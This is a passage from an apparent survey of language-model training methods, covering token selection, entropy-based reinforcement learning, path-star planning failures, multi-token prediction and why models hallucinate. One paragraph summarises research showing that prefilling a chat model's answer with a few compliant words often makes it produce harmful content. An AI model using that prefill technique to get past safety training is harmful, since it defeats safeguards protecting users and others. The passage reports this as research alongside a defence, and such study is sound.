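Rho-1's rule only chooses which words the model is trained to predict. The words it skips stay in the context for later predictions, which limits what the rule can do about bad text. If a web page recommends a dangerous dose in fluent medical prose, leaving the number out of the loss stops the model from learning to write it there, but the model still learns to continue the page as if the number were right.

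### Uncertain words in reinforcement learning

The simpler algorithms for reinforcement learning give every token of an answer the same weight. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, asked which tokens the training needs. They ranked them by entropy:

$$H_t=-\sum_j p_{t,j}\,\log p_{t,j}$$

Here $p_{t,j}$ is the probability the model gives to token j at position t. Entropy is high where the model is undecided, whichever token it then writes. In over a million tokens of mathematical reasoning by Qwen3 8B, half had an entropy below 0.01, and a fifth were above 0.672, which is about the entropy of a 60:40 choice between two words. Typical high-entropy tokens were words such as "wait," "however," "since" and "suppose," where the reasoning can take a new direction, while typical low-entropy tokens were word endings and pieces of formulas.

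The experiment differed from an existing algorithm that rewards correct final answers only in computing the policy gradient from the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. With Qwen3 32B, this raised the score on the 2024 AIME from 55.8 to 63.5 and on the 2025 AIME from 45.6 to 56.7, compared with training on all tokens. The gains on each exam were about 5 points for the 14-billion-parameter model and about 1 point for the 8-billion-parameter model. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on the other 80% of tokens gave much worse results.

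It is not surprising that half the tokens can be dropped, since here too, training on a word the model is nearly sure of changes the model almost not at all. It is more surprising that dropping another 30% could improve the larger models. Wang and colleagues think that the remaining tokens make the model explore more, and that small models lack the capacity to benefit from this. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models did slightly worse with 10% of tokens than with 20%, and clearly worse with all of them. But the selectively trained models also wrote longer answers, by about 1,400 tokens on average for the largest one, and longer reasoning may account for part of the gain. Evidence from outside the Qwen family is weak. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters also did better with a fifth of the tokens, but both versions scored so low that the team gives the result little weight.

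Not everyone agrees that uncertain tokens deserve the emphasis. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) describes two camps, one that strengthens updates where entropy is high and one that favours tokens with low entropy to keep the model stable. Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Matter?*, reran the 20% rule on the older Qwen2.5 models. The table sets their averages over six mathematics test sets beside those of Wang and colleagues, who used a different and on the whole easier selection of tests:

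| Study and model | All tokens | Top 20% by entropy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues, 1.5B | 12.2 | 11.6 | −0.5 |
| Lv and colleagues, 3B | 18.5 | 17.9 | −0.7 |
| Lv and colleagues, 7B | 29.1 | 29.9 | +0.8 |
| Wang and colleagues, 8B | 53.7 | 54.2 | +0.5 |
| Wang and colleagues, 14B | 61.4 | 64.4 | +3.0 |
| Wang and colleagues, 32B | 66.6 | 70.7 | +4.1 |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In both, the rule doesn't help small models, and the clear gains begin at 14 billion parameters, a size for which Lv and colleagues have no results. Lv and colleagues also capped answers at 4,096 tokens, compared with about 20,000 in the earlier study. They used a single random seed, so differences of half a point mean little.

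Lv and colleagues propose a rule of their own that also considers which token the model picked. For a sampled token with probability p at a position with entropy H, they compute

$$\text{RSI}=1+\frac{\log p}{H}$$

and train only on tokens whose value lies in a middle range, from −6 to 0.8 for their 7-billion-parameter model. Suppose the model is choosing 60:40 between two words. The index is 0.24 for the likelier word and −0.36 for the other, so training uses the token either way. At 99:1 the likelier word gets 0.82 and drops out as too predictable. The unlikely one gets about −81 and drops out as a fluke. By itself, such a fluke would produce a strong push in a place where the model had good reason to be nearly certain.

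This rule beat training on all tokens by 2.1 to 3.3 points at the three sizes. But the upper limit differed between models, and each model's limit was the one of three values that did best on the same tests used for the reported scores. With the other two values, the gains ranged from 0.1 to 1.1 points, which is probably a fairer estimate.

### Finding the words that decide an answer

*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* gives a mathematical reason why entropy helps identify important words. Where the model is almost certain of the next word, finding out whether the answer succeeded can't, on average, change that prediction much. This rules out most low-entropy positions, but a high-entropy word isn't necessarily important, since a model can be as uncertain between "big" and "large" as between "safe" and "unsafe."

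Abdin, Aneja and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) describe a more direct test of each word's effect in the *Phi-4 Technical Report*. They stop an answer partway, let the model finish it many times, and measure how often the result is correct. If this pass rate is 0.4 just before a token and 0.8 just after it, that token has doubled the chance of success. They call tokens that change the pass rate sharply pivotal. To avoid testing every position, their search procedure measures the change over a long stretch of the answer, splits the stretch in two if the change is large, and repeats until it reaches single tokens.

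Pivotal tokens can have ordinary probabilities, and many improbable tokens change nothing. In one illustration from the report, a token with a probability of 0.12 greatly reduced the chance of solving the problem. If the model recovers and reaches a correct answer, and developers then use that answer as a demonstration, the loss pushes this harmful token up with a strength of 0.88, more than it pushes most of the useful ones.

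Microsoft turned the pivotal tokens into preference pairs. The two sides of each pair share the question and the opening of the answer but differ in the next token, which raises the pass rate on one side and lowers it on the other. This isolates the choice that affects the pass rate, whereas two complete answers may differ in hundreds of irrelevant words. According to the report, this stage helped most on tests of scientific and mathematical reasoning, while pairs of whole answers marked by a judge model helped most on a chat test that also uses a judge. The search takes a lot of computation because every measurement requires many complete answers, and it works only for questions whose answers a program can check.

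There is some evidence about where direct feedback changes a chat model's text. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Bill Yuchen Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) took answers written by Llama 2 7B Chat, which had been trained on demonstrations and preferences, and gave the base model the same text up to each position. The base model's first choice matched the chat model's token at about 78% of positions, and its top three choices included that token at 92%. Many of the differences were in style, such as greetings, transitions and disclaimers, and they were most frequent near the beginning of an answer.

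In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found the same concentration for harmful requests. The predictions of chat models differed from those of their base models mainly over the first few tokens. When the researchers began a base model's answer with a phrase such as "I cannot," it usually went on to refuse, much as a chat model would. A chat model often produced the harmful content when they began its answer with a few words of compliance.

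These comparisons give both models the same earlier words, so small differences later in an answer don't mean that the later words are unimportant. After "I cannot help with that," a base model can predict the rest of a refusal from the many refusals in its training data. The opening words determine what kind of document the answer is, and ordinary prediction supplies much of the rest. Qi and colleagues also trained a model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. After this training, starting the model's answer with compliant words was less likely to produce a harmful answer.

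## When easy words hide the decision that matters

The opening words of an answer often determine the rest. Next-token prediction can fail to teach a model how to choose them, even when every training text opens correctly. During training, the model sees the true earlier words at every step, and it can use them to predict the later words without learning how to choose the opening. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) demonstrated this in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* with a puzzle that a person could solve in a few seconds with a pencil.

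### A puzzle with one hard step

The puzzle uses what they call a path-star graph, in which several paths lead outward from one central point. Every point has a random number as its label. Suppose the centre is 17 and there are two paths:

- 17 → 42 → 8 → 63 → 91
- 17 → 5 → 70 → 29 → 36

The model receives the eight links in random order, followed by the start (17) and the goal (91). It has to write the path between them: 17, 42, 8, 63, 91.

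The only choice comes at 17, where the path could continue to 42 or to 5. The simplest way to decide is to work backwards from the goal, 91. Only 63 leads to 91, only 8 leads to 63, and only 42 leads to 8, so the path must go from 17 to 42.

In training, however, the model is given 42 when it predicts 8, so it only needs to find the link that starts with 42 and copy the other end. The same method gives 63 and 91 and never uses the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

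Once the model has learned this shortcut, it gives the later points probabilities close to 1, so they contribute almost nothing more to training, even at earlier positions. This matters because 63 and 8 are also the intermediate results of the backward calculation.

The model must then learn the whole backward calculation from a single word, 42. Suppose the network could try ten operations at each of the three backward steps. Only one of the 1,000 combinations reliably gives the right first point, and a combination with two correct steps scores no better than one with none. If 63 and 8 still counted as targets, the model could learn the steps one at a time and would have only about 30 possibilities to try. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove a version of this argument under simplifying assumptions. They acknowledge that the real search might be easier, because the same lookup works at every step.

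In their experiments it was still too hard. They trained three networks on 200,000 graphs of a given shape and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. GPT-2 large had already trained on ordinary text, while a smaller GPT model and a Mamba model started from scratch. Here are the percentages of complete paths that GPT-2 large got right, along with the results of two remedies:

| Paths from the centre | Points per path, with the centre | Random choice of path | Ordinary training | Earlier answer hidden | Answer reversed |
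|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

With ordinary training, the model picked a path at random and then followed it. The other two networks did no better. To confirm that the models relied on this shortcut, the researchers started the answer with a randomly chosen first step and let the models continue. With up to ten paths, all three models followed the chosen path to its end at least 95% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

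*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) reports that a model learns the start first, then the goal, which always comes at the same position, and then the points between them by the shortcut. Its accuracy on the first choice stays at chance on new graphs but keeps improving on the training graphs, because the model memorises them.

This failure is different from the accumulation of small errors, a more familiar criticism of next-token prediction. A model with a 1% chance of error at each token has about an 87% chance of making at least one error in 200 tokens. Software that checks the output and backtracks could correct some of those errors. On the path-star graph, the model fails at the first step because it never learned how to choose the first point. When given the right one, it completed even 40-step paths with high accuracy.

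### Reversing or hiding the answer

If the model has to write the path backwards, starting with 91, every step is a simple lookup, because only one link leads into each point. GPT-2 large then solved all the graphs, and the networks trained from scratch solved all but those with 20 paths. So the networks can learn the backward calculation, although they didn't learn it from paths written forwards.

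The other remedy keeps the order but hides the earlier part of the answer. The model sees the graph followed by a row of identical placeholders and must predict the whole path. Because it can't see 42, it can't just look up the link from there. During training, accuracy rose first on the points near the goal and only later on those near the start, which suggests that the model learned to work backwards without being told to. This training is much harder, though. The small GPT model succeeded only on the easiest graph and Mamba on none, usually because they couldn't fit even the training examples.

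Bachmann and Nagarajan found a milder version of the problem in three-digit addition. Carries move from right to left, so the first digit of a sum can depend on all the others. A small transformer learned fastest when it wrote the sum backwards, a little more slowly when the earlier digits were hidden, and slowest with ordinary training.

Reversal only helps if the reverse order is easier. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks that reversal wouldn't make easier, and chose open-ended ones with many correct answers. One of their examples is the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The punchline comes last, but whoever invents the joke needs it before choosing "shoes" and "spies". In their simplest task, the model sees many examples of two children followed by their shared parent, and has to produce new ones. Putting the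 parent first would make this easy. But in another task, the model has to produce three points that are all linked to each other, so each point has to fit the other two. They argue that for some of these tasks, no order of writing makes next-token prediction easy.

The researchers measured the share of a model's outputs that were valid, different from each other and absent from the training data. Fine-tuning Gemma 2B with the earlier part of the answer hidden raised this share on all four tasks and reduced copying from the training data. Ordinary training failed less badly here than on the path-star graph. The researchers describe the result as inefficient use of data, since the model learns something, but learns it poorly.

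### Predicting several tokens, or a summary of the rest

Hiding the whole answer is impractical for trillions of tokens of ordinary text. Multi-token prediction is a compromise. The model still sees the true text up to position t, but small additional output modules predict tokens further ahead from the same hidden state. For τ tokens in total, the loss is

$$L_{\text{multi}}=-\sum_t\sum_{k=1}^{\tau}\log p_\theta(x_{t+k}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

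With k = 1, this is ordinary next-token prediction. The terms with larger k make the shortcut less useful, because predicting 63 while seeing only 17 takes more than one lookup. Developers can discard the extra modules after training or use them to generate text faster.

Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, tested how far this helps. They trained small transformers on graphs with two paths, so random choice gives 50%:

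| Training target | Path length 6 | Path length 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | 45 | 45 |
| Next token and 1 more | 66 | 48 |
| Next token and 2 more | 89 | 46 |
| Next token and 4 more | 97 | 48 |
| Next token and an unordered list of the rest | 100 | 100 |

Four extra tokens nearly solved the shorter graph but didn't help with the longer one, probably because they didn't reach far enough towards the goal, where the backward calculation starts.

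The last row is an example of predicting a summary of the future. The model still predicts the next token, and a single extra module predicts which tokens will appear in the rest of the text, but not where. At 17, the model must therefore predict 42, 8, 63 and 91 together. It can find 63 with one backward lookup, 8 with two and 42 with three, so the easier predictions again help it learn the harder ones.

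In real documents, such a list contains many words that nobody could predict, so Mahajan and colleagues also tried a learned summary. They trained a second model to read text from right to left. The summary is this model's hidden state after it reads the rest of a document, and the main model's extra module learns to match it. In a version of the parent-and-children task that strings several unrelated families together, the list of future tokens stopped helping once there were more than six families. The learned summary kept speeding up training, apparently because the backward model attended mostly to the family in question.

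The team then trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and other text. For mathematics and code, the scores are the percentage of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts:

| Test | Next token | Next token and 1 more | Next token and learned summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 71.8 | 73.6 | 76.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 53.1 | 55.2 | 55.9 |
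| GSM8K | 71.6 | 67.8 | 70.5 |
| MATH | 34.2 | 30.9 | 35.1 |
| MBPP (code) | 65.7 | 67.2 | 68.3 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 47.8 | 54.1 | 54.1 |

The summary improved five of the six scores, although the gain on MATH was smaller than the statistical uncertainty. It also roughly doubled the computation, because the backward model is as large as the main one. Mahajan and colleagues argue that the extra computation is reasonable when text is scarcer than computing power. But they didn't compare the summary with using the same computation for a larger next-token model, so we don't know which is the better use of it. At 3 billion parameters, the summary raised the GSM8K score from 41.0 to 43.6 and made little difference elsewhere.

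Earlier results on ordinary language were modest too. In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024), a model with 7 billion parameters did no better on standard question-answering tests when it learned to predict two tokens at once, and slightly worse with four. Its summaries improved a little. On a collection of news articles, a measure of overlap with human summaries rose from 16.9 to 17.3 with two tokens and 17.6 with four.

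Researchers continue to look for better training targets. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) trains the model to predict which upcoming tokens will come sooner, which is easier than predicting their exact positions. *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) reviews several such methods and concludes that they can get substantially more from the same amount of text. All these methods still train the model on documents alone.

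### Why a reward can succeed after prediction stalls

Direct feedback can also help with a related problem, in which some training texts include the reasoning but most leave it out. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, using the task of predicting parity, which is whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones.

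The main experiment used strings of 50 random bits. In three quarters of the training texts, the answer, which is the parity of all 50 bits, immediately follows the string. The remaining quarter first give the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on up to all 50.

The short texts are extremely hard to learn from. Flipping any one bit changes the answer, so a model that accounts for 49 bits still has a 50% chance of being wrong. As on the path-star graph, partial progress doesn't make its answers more accurate. The long texts are easy to learn from because each entry depends only on the previous entry and one new bit.

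The transformer soon learned to write the long answers correctly. It also learned how often texts are long, as a calibrated predictor should. When it sampled words from its predicted probabilities, it wrote a long, correct answer 25% of the time and a short guess the other 75%. Half of the guesses were right, so its accuracy was 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5%.

In the main test, however, the model always wrote its most probable next token, and its accuracy stayed around 50% even after some ten million training texts. The reason follows from the mixture. Let p be the share of long texts. A long answer always begins with the first bit. A short answer matches the first bit half the time by chance. The first bit is therefore the likelier opening, with probability p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2. After it, the probability that the answer continues is

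$$P(\text{continue}\mid\text{first bit})=\frac{p}{(1+p)/2}=\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

For p = 0.25 this is 0.4, so the model stops after one token, having only repeated the first bit. It continues only if p is above one third, and experiments with different mixtures found the same threshold. The network was large enough for the task, since even a small transformer can represent parity, but it had too few examples to learn the direct answer. For 50 bits, the number needed is unrealistic.

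Next, the researchers rewarded the model for correct answers. In the simplest method they tested, the model writes many answers, a program discards the wrong ones, and the model trains on the rest by next-token prediction. Long answers are always right and short ones half the time, so each round doubles the odds of a long answer:

$$\frac{p_{n+1}}{1-p_{n+1}}=2\,\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}$$

If long answers start at 25% of the total, their share rises to 40% after one round, which is past the threshold, while passing it from a start of 1% takes six rounds. In the experiments, accuracy rose from chance to 100% almost immediately, and the typical answer grew from 1 token to 50. Other reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results, though starting the rewards too early in training could fail.

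The model had already learned from the documents how to compute parity, and the reward only made it use that method every time. Better documents could have done the same, since next-token prediction solved the task without any reward when three quarters of the texts were long. A reward probably wouldn't help the path-star model in this way. With two paths, half its answers are correct, but those are the same kind of correct paths it has already trained on, and they don't show how to choose the first step.

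### Does this happen in ordinary text?

Path-star graphs and strings of random bits are very unlike normal documents. Bachmann and Nagarajan say it is unclear whether the failure they found extends to ordinary text generation, and they did not test very large models. A model that has seen step-by-step path-finding elsewhere might solve the puzzle.

Written reasoning removes the difficulty. If the text works backwards from 91 to 42 before giving the path, 42 is as easy to predict as any other point. Much mathematical text has this form, and developers now deliberately add worked reasoning to the training data, as in Olmo 3. Ordinary training also seems to leave models with some foresight. *Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025) reports that the hidden states of standard language models contain a lot of information about tokens beyond the next one, and that small additions to the network can extract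 it. This doesn't show that the models plan, since many later words are predictable from the same context as the next one.

Much writing presents events in a different order from the one in which the author decided on them. Bachmann and Nagarajan give the example of a story in which a friend turns against the hero and later proves to have been a double agent. The author had to invent the secret before writing the betrayal, but the model reads the betrayal first, and the earlier events then make the explanation easy to predict. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that a model trained this way would introduce arbitrary conflicts and then force a resolution, but they have not tested this. It is also unclear who would write out the planning behind thousands of novels.

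The problem is probably less severe in ordinary text than on the path-star graph, where the previous point is enough to predict the next one with certainty. In ordinary text, earlier words usually only narrow down what comes next. Suppose a pharmacist answers the question about alcohol with "No" and then gives the reason. The "No" makes a warning more likely, but the model still has to know something about the medicine to predict which warning. The model therefore still has some loss on the later words, and training on them can teach it what it needs to predict the opening word.

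Tsilivis and colleagues tested their explanation on less artificial tasks. They trained GPT-2 models from scratch to multiply two five-digit numbers, with the working shown in a quarter of the examples. After training on prediction alone, the accuracy of the models' most probable answer was near zero. Training with a reward then raised it rapidly. With seven-digit numbers and working in only a tenth of the examples, the models never learned to write out the working, so the reward could not reinforce it.

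The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K with the reasoning removed from 95% of the solutions. Its accuracy levelled off below that of a model trained on complete solutions. Reinforcement learning quickly raised its accuracy to that level and then beyond it. The new answers no longer resembled the fine-tuning examples and probably drew on pretraining. The parity analysis assumes that correct reasoning appears somewhere in the documents, even if rarely. That is plausible for school mathematics, but much less certain for a novelist's plan or the judgement behind a tactful reply.

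## What predicting human text teaches about what people want

Few documents spell out the judgement behind a tactful reply, but many record how people reacted to one. On a health forum, "I had three beers on it and felt fine" may draw the response "Please don't rely on this", while a careful answer draws thanks. To predict such responses well, a model has to learn something about which answers people approve of. The argument that prediction teaches people's wishes has four steps:

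1. What people write depends on what they know, what they are trying to do and what they think of other people's conduct.
2. Predicting their text well therefore requires some model of these things.
3. A good enough predictor therefore contains a model of what people approve of.
4. A suitable prompt can make the predictor write accordingly.

The last step is the weakest, because a model can represent what people approve of and still write something else.

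### Modelling the people who write

*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book on AI risk, illustrates the second step with a transcript in which a student questions a physics professor. The professor thinks silently before answering, so the transcript leaves out the thoughts that the answer depends on. If the answer is new, the model can't have memorised it, so predicting it takes reasoning about physics at least as good as the professor's. Likewise, predicting what a pharmacist says after deciding that a full list of side effects would only frighten the patient takes judgement at least as good as the pharmacist's. However, a model can also lower its loss a long way by learning how professors and pharmacists usually talk.

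Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that people who think a system trained to predict words can only learn statistics about words are confusing the training target with the computation that training produces. A child may learn addition partly because it predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but the child ends up doing addition. The essay also cites a study of how Anthropic's model Claude predicts line breaks. The network represents quantities such as the position in the line as curves in a six-dimensional space, and rotates the curves to compare them. This computation is more than counting which words tend to follow which, but the study doesn't show how well a model represents what people want.

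Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, compare a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. The "camera" is the whole process that turns events in the world into training text, including how web pages are scraped and filtered. They doubt that a model could predict text well by simulating only its author, because what people write depends on their surroundings. They expect a model to represent the author's immediate surroundings in some detail and the rest of the world more coarsely. The comparison also shows that a model can learn about a wish only if the wish affects the text. For example, if a patient finds a useless answer, closes the page and phones a pharmacist, the model has no text from which to learn that the answer was useless.

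Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has pointed out that predicting what a person will write can take more ability than writing it, so human ability sets no upper limit on the task. One of his examples uses a hash function, which easily turns a text into a code but is practically impossible to reverse. Anyone with a computer can publish a list of codes, each followed by the text that produced it. To predict each text from its code, a model would have to reverse the function. Similarly, people make mistakes without trying, but a model has to work out which mistake comes next.

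This claim is about perfect prediction, and real models are far from perfect. Critics compare it to a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees an encrypted version of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but a player who ignores the message still wins a third of the time, so the difficulty of perfect play is a poor guide to what a player will learn. A language model also has many easier ways to lower its loss than reversing hash functions. When a model does become more capable than the writer, training directs the extra ability towards predicting what the writer would write, including the writer's mistakes.

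### Prompts as evidence about the author

If a model is trained on records of human chess games, its most probable moves will be the ones a human would make, even if its network could find better ones. But if the records name the winner before listing the moves, a prompt that begins "White wins" makes good moves for White more probable.

Hubinger and colleagues describe prompting as conditioning, in which the model treats the prompt as an observation, infers what state of the world most likely produced it, and continues the text accordingly. They stress that a prompt can supply only observations, not facts. A hospital pharmacist could have written the heading "Advice from a hospital pharmacist", but so could someone selling supplements. Even a web address attached to a training document could be fake or mislabelled.

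Some invented numbers show how much a good clue can help. Suppose that careful authors wrote half the texts that answer a certain question, and that 5% of their answers are wrong. Careless authors wrote the other half, and 55% of theirs are wrong, so 30% of all answers are wrong. Now the prompt includes a reference to the official leaflet, which careful authors give four times as often as careless ones. The odds that the author is careful rise from 1:1 to 4:1, and the expected share of wrong answers falls to

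$$0.8\times 0.05+0.2\times 0.55=0.15$$

The same inference can make answers worse. If questions full of spelling mistakes usually appear on forums with poor answers, a good predictor will continue such a question with a poor answer. Asking the model to reason in writing doesn't remove the problem because, as Hubinger and colleagues note, the reasoning is only as trustworthy as the reasoner the model is predicting. They also warn that a model may predict another AI system's output without the model's users realising it.

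### When 30% of the texts are wrong

Now take the same question without any clue about the author. A calibrated model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text, so if 30% of the texts give the wrong answer, the best predictor gives it a probability of 0.3. Compare its average loss on the answer with that of a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.99:

$$0.7\log_2\frac{1}{0.7}+0.3\log_2\frac{1}{0.3}\approx 0.88\ \text{bits}$$

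$$0.7\log_2\frac{1}{0.99}+0.3\log_2\frac{1}{0.01}\approx 2.00\ \text{bits}$$

The more truthful model has more than twice the loss, and further training would push it back towards giving the wrong answer 30% of the time. This would happen even if its hidden states perfectly distinguished the right answer from the wrong one.

How often the model then writes the wrong answer depends on how the software picks words from the probabilities. It can sample them in proportion, or always take the likeliest. Suppose the correct reply to a question about alcohol is "no":

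| First word of the answer in the texts | Wrong when sampling | Wrong when taking the likeliest word |
|---|---|---|
| 70% "no", 30% "yes" | 30% | 0% |
| The same, with signs of a careful author in the prompt | 15% | 0% |
| 25% "no", 25% "avoid", 20% "don't", 30% "yes" | 30% | 100% |
| 40% "no", 60% "yes" | 60% | 100% |

Always choosing the most likely word removes the errors if most texts give the right answer in the same words. If the right answers are split among three wordings, a wrong "yes" can still be the most likely word, even though most authors would disagree with it. If most texts are wrong, the model gives the wrong answer every time. A prompt can still help then if the authors who get it right write in a recognisably different way. Otherwise, developers have to change the documents so that the right answer becomes the likely one, or use feedback on the answer itself.

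Direct feedback can override the word frequencies a model learned from human text. In an example from If Anyone Builds It, ChatGPT may be able to predict that a dirty joke will end in a swear word and still write a different punchline, because its later training discouraged swearing.

### Unusual answers are harder to write

Training on frequencies also affects tasks that have a single correct answer. In one experiment in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), each article in a sentence had been swapped with a neighbouring word, and the model had to restore the order. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were both more accurate when the correct output was a probable sentence, even though the rule doesn't depend on probability. In one case, GPT-4 put the articles back correctly but also changed the ending from "he takes more in" to the more usual "he takes in more".

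A probable output usually comes from a more probable input, so this experiment alone can't separate their effects. The paper's further experiments suggest that the output's probability matters more. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports a larger effect from the same line of work. GPT-4 correctly decoded a message in a simple cipher 51% of the time when the message was a probable sentence and 13% of the time when it was an improbable string of words.

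Bayes' rule gives a simple explanation. The odds between two candidate outputs are

$$\frac{P(\text{output}_1\mid\text{input})}{P(\text{output}_2\mid\text{input})}=\frac{P(\text{input}\mid\text{output}_1)}{P(\text{input}\mid\text{output}_2)}\times\frac{P(\text{output}_1)}{P(\text{output}_2)}$$

A system that applied the cipher perfectly would rule out every wrong output, however common it was in ordinary text. For a network that applies it imperfectly, the input might be only ten times as likely under the correct output as under a wrong one. If the wrong output is a hundred times as common in ordinary text, the network gives it ten times the probability of the correct one.

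This matters because people often want something unusual, such as a faithful copy of a badly written sentence or advice that goes against the common view. However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models. A newer model that works through a cipher letter by letter in writing should apply it more accurately, so the difference should shrink.

### Why prediction produces false statements

A language model can learn to state falsehoods even from training text that contains no errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* by comparing the task of writing true statements with the task of recognising them.

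They divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. The training text contains only valid statements. Now imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are errors drawn at random from E. To use the language model as a judge, call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If the model misjudges a share err_test of the items, the probability err that it writes an error satisfies

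$$\text{err}\ \ge\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the training text above the threshold and the share of the model's output above it.

The proof is short:

- Suppose that the model accepts a fraction f of the errors as valid. There are f|E| of these, each with a probability above 1/|E|, so together the model writes them with a probability above f.
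- Suppose also that the model rejects valid statements that make up a fraction m of the training text. By the definition of δ, at least m − δ of the model's own output also falls below the threshold. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that output, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest consists of errors.

Adding the two amounts gives f + m − |V|/|E| − δ. Each kind of item makes up half the test, so f + m = 2 err_test, and the sum equals the bound, 2 err_test − |V|/|E| − δ.

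For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny, because each person has 364 wrong dates and only two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". The term δ should also be small after pretraining. If the probabilities of all the statements above the threshold are multiplied by a common factor, and all probabilities are then rescaled to sum to one, the loss changes at a rate equal to δ in size as the factor moves away from 1. Unless δ is zero, a small adjustment of this kind would therefore lower the loss, and training tends to make it.

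The remaining term, err_test, is large for facts that follow no pattern. Nothing in a person's name or profession reveals their birthday, so a model that has never read it can't tell the right date from a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this happens using a method that goes back to Alan Turing, in which the share of observations seen exactly once estimates the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem also subtracts other terms, including δ and one for sampling error that depends on the number of training examples. Before subtracting δ, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18% with a hundred million examples and only about 8% with a million.

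"I don't know" would count as valid, so a model could avoid all these errors by always writing it. But a calibrated model writes it only as often as it appears in the training text, and people who don't know someone's birthday rarely publish a page saying so. Kalai and Vempala proved a similar result earlier, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, for a setting without prompts or the option to abstain.

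The abstract of a talk by Vempala (2026), also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attributes false statements partly to training by next-word prediction. However, the proof does not depend on the model predicting one word at a time. It applies to any model fitted to the distribution of text, so predicting whole sentences or paragraphs would not avoid the bound. In another talk on *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala calls the work "entirely theoretical". The theorem assumes that each fact has only one wording and that the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect real models to do worse, since they also copy errors from their training text.

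Other errors happen because a model is bad at a task, not because it lacks facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained to reason in writing, spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

Scoring the answers directly doesn't guarantee an improvement. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With probability c of being right, an answer then earns on average

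$$c-(1-c)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if c is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.9, a mistake costs nine points.

### Reading a reward from the probabilities

If a predictor contains a model of what people approve of, developers could perhaps extract it and use it as a reward. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe writing as a series of decisions in which the text so far is the situation, the next token is the action, and the reward is unstated. Imitation copies the decisions in the examples, while inverse reinforcement learning is used to find a reward that would make those decisions sensible.

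Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, argue that next-token prediction has already solved one version of this problem. They interpret the score z that the network computes for a token as the total reward to expect after choosing it. Write V for the logarithm of the sum in the softmax formula, which then represents the value of the text so far. The reward for the token at position t is its score minus the value of the text that results:

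$$r_t=z_t-V_{t+1}=\log p_t+V_t-V_{t+1}$$

Over a whole answer, the values cancel except for the first, which depends only on the prompt:

$$\sum_t r_t=\log p_\theta(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt})+V_1$$

This reward is therefore always higher for the more probable of two answers to the same prompt. If 70% of texts give the right answer and 30% give the wrong one, the right answer's reward is higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If 60% give the wrong answer and 40% the right one, the wrong answer's reward is higher by about 0.41.

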